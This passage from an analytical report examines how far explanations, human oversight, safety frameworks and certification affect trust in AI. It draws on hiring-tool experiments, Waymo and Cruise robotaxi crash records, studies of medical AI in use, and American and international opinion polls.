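Participants also changed the good scores. Measured against the graduate students' ratings, these changes added an average error of about 15 points. The changes to the bad scores averaged 27 points, so they could have removed at most 27 points of error each. If q is the share of scores that are bad, human review can reduce the average error only if

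27q > 15(1 − q)

This requires q to be above about 36%. If a smaller share of scores were bad, the company would get more accurate ratings on average by leaving the algorithm's scores alone.

This calculation is a harsh test of the reviewers. The benchmark came from only six students, and participants had to rate every applicant, whereas a real reviewer might intervene only when a score looked clearly wrong. One large error can also matter more than several small ones, particularly if someone loses an interview because of it. Still, letting people overrule a system can make decisions worse if they overrule good outputs as well as bad ones.

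Ventura and colleagues explain that reviewers who depend too much on automation may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The hiring tool makes the second mistake more likely, since it rejects applicants before any recruiter sees them. A recruiter who reviewed only the applicants it selected could never find a wrongful rejection, however careful they were.

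In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. If he is right, applicants who trust a hiring tool because "a human makes the final decision" may be relying on a check that rarely works.

Oversight may work better if the procedure makes the reviewer think first. Raees and Papangelis list several measures that helped people rely on AI more appropriately in the studies they reviewed. These include offering a second opinion and cognitive forcing, which can mean requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The review lists common feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect.

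### When a fall in trust is a success

A feature that helps people see a system's faults should lower their trust in a faulty system. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." In another paper, Atf and Lewis describe a conflict between explanations, which prompt people to question a system, and full trust, which means not constantly doubting it.

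A simple model shows what honest information should do to trust. Suppose half of all hiring tools are good, and an explanation reveals a visible fault in 80% of the bad tools and 10% of the good ones. A recruiter starts with some belief about the chance that a tool is good and updates it correctly, using Bayes' rule, after seeing whether the explanation reveals a fault. The average belief would change as follows:

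| Belief before the explanation | Afterwards, for good tools | Afterwards, for bad tools | Afterwards, for all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 13% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 46% | 67% |

The recruiter in the second row starts with the right belief. Explanations then raise trust in good tools and lower it in bad ones by the same amount, so average trust does not change. Researchers who reported only this average would conclude that the explanations had no effect, even though they were very useful. In the third row the recruiter starts too trusting, and average trust falls by 13 points.

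If a feature raises trust on average across good and bad systems, either people were too distrustful before or the feature increases their trust without informing them. The bar charts in the experiment on applicants seem to have had the second effect, since they led people to follow bad scores more closely and made no significant difference with good ones. When Angerschmid and colleagues described a system as unfair, people trusted it less, which was a reasonable response to the information.

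Oversight creates a similar problem for companies that publish honest figures. Suppose one company reports that its recruiters overrule the hiring tool in 5% of cases, and another reports 0%. Applicants might prefer the second tool because it seems to make no mistakes, but its recruiters may be approving every decision without checking it. The first company could lose trust because its recruiters overrule the tool when they should. To compare the tools fairly, applicants would also need to know how often each was wrong and how many of those errors the recruiters caught.

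### Which experiments can tell the difference

An experiment can show whether a change in trust is justified only if it reports the results for good and bad advice separately. Seven of the experiments described above tested whether adding or changing an explanation affects users in general. Their main results compare as follows:

| Experiment | Main results | Do they separate good advice from bad? |
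|---|---|---|
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Stated trust and distance from the algorithm's score | Yes |
| *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* | Stated trust and reliance on good and bad advice | Yes |
| Cau and Spano | Accuracy, reliance and mental effort | Partly |
| Szymczyk and colleagues | Understanding and stated trust | No |
| Bezzaoui and colleagues | Stated trust, ease of use and agreement with the AI | No |
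| *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* | Ratings of usefulness, clarity and trust | No |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Ratings of understanding and trust | No |

The two experiments that fully separate good advice from bad both found that explanations increased reliance on bad advice. The clearest increases in trust come from the two experiments that report only ratings. Four experiments are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason for caution about reports that explanations build trust.

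Suitable experiments are scarce in the wider literature too. A 2024 survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that most of the studies it compared on trust measured it subjectively. From 729 search results on reliance and related topics, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Many of the others were reviews or had no human participants, for example, so 22 out of 729 is not the share of trust experiments that used a good measure.

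Even careful questionnaires may not separate trust from a guess about accuracy. Ventura and colleagues asked people, after each skin image, how much they trusted the AI's prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants barely distinguished the three. If trust ratings mostly reflect estimates of accuracy, researchers could ask for the estimate directly and compare it with how often the system was right.

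## Evidence from systems in use: driverless cars and medical AI

People use driverless cars and medical AI with their own safety or their patients' health at stake, so these systems provide evidence about trust that most experiments cannot. Both fields have established safety frameworks, and companies, hospitals and regulators record much of what happens once a system is in use.

### What the standards for driverless cars require

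Three main standards apply to driverless cars. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even when every part works as designed, for instance when the software does not recognise a person lying in the road. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the complete vehicle. It lists topics the developer must consider but sets no maximum crash rate.

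US federal law does not require companies to follow any of these standards, though some states, including California, require a permit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general benchmark that self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, reviews each new version of its software against its own approval guidelines and justifies that process in a safety case. To test how well the software avoids collisions, Waymo compares it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard. After release, the company uses its crash record to check these judgements. A good record therefore supports the safety case but cannot show that writing the safety case made the cars safer.

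### Crash rates against human drivers

The newest figures, which Waymo announced on September 24, 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
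| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo had about 180. For serious injuries, the numbers are roughly 58 and 3. Three is a small count, but even allowing generously for chance, the reduction in serious injuries would be at least 85%. Deaths are too rare to compare separately, because at the US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over Waymo's whole distance.

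Waymo builds the benchmark by dividing the number of passenger cars in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

Without that last assumption, the human benchmark would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison includes no such adjustment and still gives 82%.

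The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

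The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. But Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had misclassified about 140. The method may even understate Waymo's advantage, because many people do not report crashes that they should.

Crash rates depend heavily on how a crash is defined. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026 under the definition used by California's utilities regulator, which counts any contact, however slight. Someone who compared this rate with the 4.06 for human drivers would conclude that Waymo crashes more often than people do.

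### What may flatter the cars

The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. It is the right comparison for judging how Waymo affects road safety today. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober drivers or taxis, but nobody publishes mileage for sober drivers, or detailed enough mileage for taxis.

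Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so the same collision is less likely to injure someone if one of the cars is empty. This could explain some of the gap in injury crashes, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since airbag deployments fell by the same percentage.

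To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi braked suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The five areas also have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

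Results for single cities are less certain than the combined result. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both figures could be right. For all cities combined, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same kinds of road.

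### More rides, but little more confidence

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. NetChoice, a technology trade association, later reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week. By October the company was operating in 15 American cities.

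Public confidence in self-driving vehicles has hardly moved. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research company JD Power, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners. Fewer than one in four said they would be comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. JD Power's confidence index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. The survey excluded people who do not own a car, who may have more use for robotaxis. But AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on annual surveys of licensed drivers rather than vehicle owners, found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years.

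The number of driverless rides can grow without any change in national opinion. If each of the 500,000 weekly rides carried a different adult, the riders would make up about 0.2% of American adults. Ten times as many riders would make up about 2%, and all of them could come from the minority who were comfortable with driverless cars from the start.

The number of rides also depends on where the cars go. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July 2026. Hubbard calculated that weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August and were 24% higher in September, when the monthly total reached a record 1,528,823. The timing suggests that faster routes helped, and there is no reason to think that Californians suddenly trusted the cars more.

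### Riders and non-riders

In an August 2024 JD Power study, 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of people in the general population who had not. Among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, the figure was 34%. JD Power concluded that experience was a main factor in trust.

The comparison cannot establish this, because riders choose to ride. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes them as adopters of new technology. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are confident in robotaxis before anyone has ridden in one. If 38% of the confident people and 3% of the others try one, 76 of the 100 riders will be confident. A survey would then find that 76% of riders are confident, the same figure JD Power reported, even if no ride had changed anyone's mind.

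Self-selection probably does not explain the whole gap. Non-riders in robotaxi cities were more confident than the national group, even though many of the people keenest on the technology in those cities had presumably become riders. But companies choose their cities, and people in San Francisco may have been more open to driverless cars before they arrived.

A better study would take people who had never used a robotaxi, offer free rides to a random half, and later survey everyone, including those who turned the offer down. Any difference between the halves would come from the offer. Researchers could also survey the same people before and after their first ride, but they would still need a comparison group in case a crash in the news changed opinions in the meantime.

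### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

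Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. A hazard analysis that covers when each action would be unsafe should identify this case. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change the software. The company had published a report on its safety management the year before.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video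 to regulators, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

The penalties were for Cruise's reporting. The company paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and in November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. By then it had halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive had resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition, so the collision was only one of several causes of Cruise's end.

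The loss of trust seems to have been mainly between Cruise and its regulators. In March 2024, five months after the collision, California allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles. In national polls by the motoring organisation AAA, 9% of drivers in both early 2023 and early 2024 said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* reports that the share had risen to 13% by January 2025.

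National polls could easily miss a local effect. JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco in July 2023, less than three months before the crash, but its next study covered five cities and a national sample. Without a repeat of the two-city survey, it is hard to tell how much confidence San Franciscans lost, or whether they blamed the car or the company.

It is impossible to say whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage.

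### What clearance of a medical tool establishes

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Clearance means that the FDA has reviewed evidence for a stated use, but it does not establish that patients do better when doctors use the tool, that the tool works equally well with another hospital's scanners and patients, or that doctors can recognise its mistakes.

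The evidence behind FDA authorisation of AI devices varies widely. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, examined the public summaries of 903 authorised devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that none had been done for 218. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised.

Randomised trials can provide evidence that clearance does not. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed that cancers between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so the smaller workload had not led radiologists to miss more cancers.

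Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a medical records software supplier, without FDA review. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and performed much worse than Epic had reported. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of the American hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

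### How often clinicians follow deployed tools

The largest field record of how doctors respond to AI comes from the German PRAIM study, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose whether to use an AI program for each mammogram, and they used it for about 261,000 of 463,000 women. The program came from Vara, and some of the company's staff co-authored the study. The program marked some scans as normal and issued an alert when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the program had classified it as highly suspicious.

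Radiologists received 3,959 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The program marked other scans as normal, but radiologists still sent 8,032 of them for further discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

An acceptance rate of 27% does not necessarily indicate distrust, since it could be close to ideal if most of the rejected alerts were false alarms. Researchers would have to follow the women flagged in the other 2,882 alerts for years to learn how many had cancer. Field studies often have this problem because doctors rarely order further tests for people they believe are healthy.

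A study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, suggests that the way managers introduce a tool can matter as much as the tool. Penda and OpenAI examined almost 40,000 visits in 2025. A language model checked the clinicians' notes and issued a red warning when it found a serious problem. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then arranged peer coaching and gave clinicians feedback on their own use of the tool. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

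OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study, so an independent repeat would help. The clinicians were also gaining experience while their managers coached them, and the effects of experience and coaching cannot be fully separated. The clinicians had the same tool before and after the coaching, so the software's validation does not explain the change.

In an earlier American study, Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) followed a sepsis warning system at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to later ones, and to confirm them when the patient had sepsis. As with robotaxi riders, some of this may be self-selection, because clinicians who like such systems respond to more alerts and so gain more experience.

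There is much less evidence on local testing. Nong and colleagues counted the hospitals that test their models but did not record whether doctors there follow the models' advice more often or more wisely. A hospital's test could easily have no effect on how much doctors rely on a model if nobody tells them the result.

### A field test of certification

No published field study appears to separate the effect of adopting a safety framework or set of principles from the effect of better performance. In the German study, every radiologist used the same certified program, so certification could not explain why they accepted some alerts and rejected others. Waymo published more safety evidence while it was improving its software, adding cities and buying cars. Any of these changes could have attracted riders.

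A staggered introduction of certification could separate them. Imagine 24 hospitals that use the same version of a diagnostic tool. An independent auditor checks every installation against a published standard before the trial starts, and the hospitals agree not to change the software until it ends. The hospitals that pass then receive their certificates in a random order, a few every two months, and each certificate appears on the screen beside the tool's advice. Researchers analyse the results with a model such as

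Yₕₜ = aₕ + bₜ + βCₕₜ + eₕₜ

Yₕₜ is the share of correct advice that doctors at hospital h follow in month t, and Cₕₜ is 1 if they can see a certificate and 0 otherwise. aₕ covers lasting differences between hospitals, bₜ covers changes that affect all of them, such as growing familiarity with the tool, and eₕₜ is random variation. Because the software stays the same, β measures the effect of the certificate alone. The researchers would repeat the analysis for incorrect advice to check whether doctors had simply become more willing to follow any advice.

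A second trial could test the framework behind the certificate. The auditor would visit hospitals in random order and have them repair any faults, but would not tell doctors the results. Error rates would show whether the audit had improved the tool. If doctors also began to rely on the tool more, they would probably have noticed the improvement themselves. The auditor could not ethically hide a dangerous fault, so a hospital with one would have to leave the trial and fix it immediately.

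Such a trial would need about 1,300 alerts with the certificate and 1,300 without to detect a rise in acceptance from 27% to 32%. Doctors at the same hospital tend to behave alike, which could double or triple those numbers. The German study recorded 3,959 alerts at its 12 sites, so the trial is feasible for a national screening programme but probably not for a single hospital.

Robotaxi companies could run a similar test more cheaply. Waymo lists 15 more American cities as "up next", according to Hong. Once the service had opened in all of them, an independent body could publicise the same safety report in each city, in random order, and count first-time riders.

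## What surveys of the public show

Opinion polls record stated trust across whole populations, and pollsters have repeated some questions for years. Polls are therefore the obvious place to look for evidence that ethics principles and safety frameworks have made the public trust AI more. But some questions concern AI systems, others the companies that build them, and others the governments that regulate them.

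### Systems, companies and governments

Four organisations put such questions to American adults in 2026. The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed them for *The Economist* on February 13–16. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people on February 17–23. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) covers Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a national poll published on September 30.

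| Subject | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | How much do you trust AI? (YouGov) | 58% not much or not at all |
| Companies | How confident are you in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? (Gottfried and colleagues) | About 60% not too much or not at all |
| Companies | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? (Gallup) | 27% a lot or some |
| Company leaders | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 74% not so much or not at all |
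| Government | How confident are you in the US government to regulate AI effectively? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 67% not too much or not at all |

The polls used different wording and answer scales, so the gap between 58% and 74% does not measure how much more Americans distrust executives than machines. The two Pew results are comparable because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. They had less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it.

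Public opinion of AI executives may have little to do with their companies' safety work. In August 2026, the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% did not trust Elon Musk of xAI, and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's experts had graded the companies' safety frameworks, giving Meta a C−, xAI a D and OpenAI a C+. Young adults distrusted the three men almost equally despite the different grades, but three cases are weak evidence, and the men are famous for much besides AI safety.

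*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons also had a negative view of AI companies. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* These are judgements of an industry, and someone could dislike the industry while trusting a chatbot to summarise a letter correctly.

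Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, includes results from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, taken in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed.

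The American result depends heavily on how the question is worded. In spring 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 13 points more than in the Ipsos poll. That gap is larger than most changes over time that pollsters report. Party loyalty also affects trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which probably explains the reversal better than any change in AI policy.

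Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted foreign powers to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The EU's lead could reflect trust earned by its strict AI Act, which had already passed, or a general preference for the EU over the other two. People with that preference would have given the same answers even if they had never heard of the Act.

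### Support for independent standards

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Ninety-one percent said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

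The question includes a trade-off, so the answer is more convincing than simple approval of safety would be. However, the question does not specify who would write the standards or check compliance. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively, so a poll that named a federal agency might have found less support.

Supporting a rule also differs from trusting the companies that follow it. People often want strict rules because they distrust an industry. At least 60% of the sample must have both backed independent standards and distrusted the leaders of AI companies, since 86% held one view and 74% held the other. The poll did not ask whether these people would trust a company more once it met the standards.

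### Trends since 2021

Most of the current polls began after the main wave of ethics principles in 2018 and 2019. They were running when NIST released its framework in 2023, when AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks that same year, and when the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22–28, 2026. In June 2026, King's College London (2026) also asked 2,055 adults in Britain about the risks and benefits of AI. The following table shows how answers to these and other repeated questions have changed.

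| Statement or feeling | Where | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | US | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | US | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | US | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| AI has more risks than benefits (King's College London) | UK | 48% (2023) | 52% (2026) |
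| AI products make me nervous (Stanford HAI) | Ipsos countries | 39% (2022) | 52% (2025) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Stanford HAI) | Ipsos countries | 52% (2022) | 59% (2025) |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data (Stanford HAI) | Ipsos countries | 50% (2023) | 48% (2025) |

Most of these measures have worsened, though the starting year affects the result. Gallup's figure for businesses fell in 2026 after two years of improvement but is still higher than in 2023. The countries in the Ipsos poll have also changed over the years, which could account for small movements in its averages.

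Almost all of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were concerned went from 38% to 52%. 2023 was also the first full year in which the public could use ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Frontier safety frameworks spread during this flat period, and they may have had no effect on concern or may have prevented a further rise.

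Although the average stayed flat, concern moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Any explanation based on principles or frameworks would have to account for both trends, and neither group is likely to have read the documents. Worry about work is a more plausible cause of the rise among adults under 30. The share of this group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

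Pew's question is a poor measure of trust because people can worry about AI that they trust to work well. A translator, for example, may worry about losing work to AI because the software translates so well. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, nevertheless took the rise in concern to mean that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it".

### Why a fall in trust would not show that frameworks failed

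A trend in trust reflects the combined effect of everything that changed over the period. Suppose safety frameworks raised trust by 4 points over three years, while news of accidents and job losses lowered it by 10. Polls would show a fall of 6 points, and a critic might conclude that the frameworks had reduced trust. To measure the frameworks' effect, researchers would need to know what trust would have been without them.

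Much else changed between 2022 and 2025. The share of Americans who said they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 47%. Stanford HAI also reports that documented AI incidents are increasing and that developers became less open about their most widely used models in 2025. A fall in trust could be a reasonable response to more incidents and less openness.

AI also became more capable, which can raise or lower trust. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at giving advice fell between 2023 and 2026, by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. Opinions of its hiring recommendations hardly changed. People can therefore think better of AI's abilities while worrying more about how employers and governments will use them.

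The effect of news on public opinion is uncertain. Quinnipiac's September poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents and came out during OpenAI's pause in training. It found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. Either the summer's events had little influence on this opinion, or something else offset their effect.

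Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved between 2023 and 2025, while companies were publishing safety frameworks, and declined in 2026. This evidence does not show that the frameworks caused either change.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

The largest study of public trust in AI comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped fund it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) analysed online answers from more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

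The researchers defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or sharing personal information with it. Asking about this willingness comes closer to measuring reliance than simply asking about trust, but the answers are still self-reported. Forty-six percent were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The study's headline figure of 54% who are "wary" combines the last two groups, so about a third of them chose the neutral answer.

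More people believed that AI systems are technically competent, for instance that they give accurate output (65%), than believed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound (52%). Willingness to trust AI also depended on its use, with 52% willing to trust it in healthcare and 42% in human resources, the field of the hiring tool.

Confidence in organisations varied more. The researchers asked how confident people were that each kind of organisation would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, 15% had low confidence in universities, 36% in large technology companies and 42% in their government. In emerging economies, only 16% had low confidence in large technology companies.

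Gillespie and colleagues then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating several relationships at once, to find out what predicts trust. The model has four predictors, and a larger coefficient means a stronger link with trust when the other predictors are held constant:

| Predictor | What it covers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient, and confidence in organisations | 0.62 |
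| Benefits | Expecting AI to produce benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Training in AI and a sense of understanding it | 0.11 |
| Risks | Concern about harm from AI | −0.08 |

The institutional predictor is by far the strongest, and the researchers conclude that laws, safeguards and confidence in institutions are the most important route to trust. Together the predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust. That is very high for a study of attitudes, and may mean that some of the questions measure nearly the same thing. Someone who is confident that companies will use AI in the public's interest has already expressed a kind of trust in AI.

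### Why the correlation does not show that safeguards create trust

The coefficient of 0.62 concerns people's beliefs about safeguards, so a government that adds a safeguard can raise trust this way only if people notice it and come to regard protection as adequate. That does not always seem to happen. In Germany, the share of people who considered the laws on AI adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, even though the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, and publicity about the law may have drawn attention to risks that people had not considered. Across the 17 countries surveyed in both years, the average rating of current safeguards did not change.

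The institutional predictor also combines belief in safeguards with confidence in organisations, so the model does not show how much of the 0.62 comes from belief in safeguards. If most of it comes from confidence in organisations, a new rule might do little to increase trust in an AI system from a company that people dislike.

Causation could also run the other way. A person who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble may conclude that the laws are good enough. Few people know what the laws contain, and judging them by their apparent results is easier.

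A general readiness to trust could produce the correlation without either belief affecting the other, because some people are more inclined than others to trust both institutions and new technology. In the study, confidence in organisations and trust in AI had a correlation of 0.54. If general readiness to trust had a correlation of 0.75 with the first and 0.72 with the second, it could produce that result by itself (0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54). National differences in how people answer surveys could also raise the correlation, because the model pools all 47 countries and people in emerging economies gave more favourable answers to both kinds of question.

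Gillespie and colleagues also asked people whether certain safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed. The right to keep one's data out of the system had the most support, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party had the least, at 74%. Respondents were predicting how they would react in an imaginary situation, and they gave up nothing by agreeing that monitoring or accountability would help. In the experiment on investment advisers, people who saw a TÜV certificate trusted FinBot no more than people who saw none. Companies can use the survey to learn which safeguards people want, but not to estimate how much trust they would gain by adopting them.

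### Changing who sets the rules

A survey experiment can avoid most of these problems by describing the same AI system to everyone and randomly varying one detail, such as whether the company, the government or an independent body sets the safety rules. If trust then differed between the groups, it would be unlikely to be because people in one group were more trusting in general.

Two of the label experiments described earlier come close to this. In Blösser and Weihrauch's experiment, participants approved of government certifiers more than of companies certifying themselves, but did not say whether they would trust the certified AI. Wischnewski and colleagues measured trust in the AI and found that a seal's effect depended on whether people trusted its issuer.

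These two results suggest that naming a regulator would have different effects in different countries. A government body might reassure people in Singapore, where 81% trust the government to regulate AI, but do much less in the United States. There, it might have opposite effects on Democrats and Republicans, depending on who is president.

An ordinary poll could include an experiment of this kind. To detect a rise from 46% to 51% in willingness to trust, researchers would need about 1,560 people for each version of the question, or about 4,700 for three versions. Pew's February survey was slightly larger. Pollsters could also add a version with no rules, to test whether having any regulator produces more trust than having none.

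### Heavy use and low stated trust

The Melbourne study found that 66% of people use AI regularly but only 46% are willing to trust it, so at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. But the researchers counted anyone who uses AI every few months as a regular user. Only 38% use it weekly or daily, which is less than the share willing to trust it.

American figures show the same thing. In YouGov's February poll, 35% trusted AI at least a fair amount. While 63% had used it, only 23% used it regularly, so all the regular users could have been among those who trusted it. In the Melbourne study, people who trusted AI more tended to use it more often, with a correlation of 0.48.

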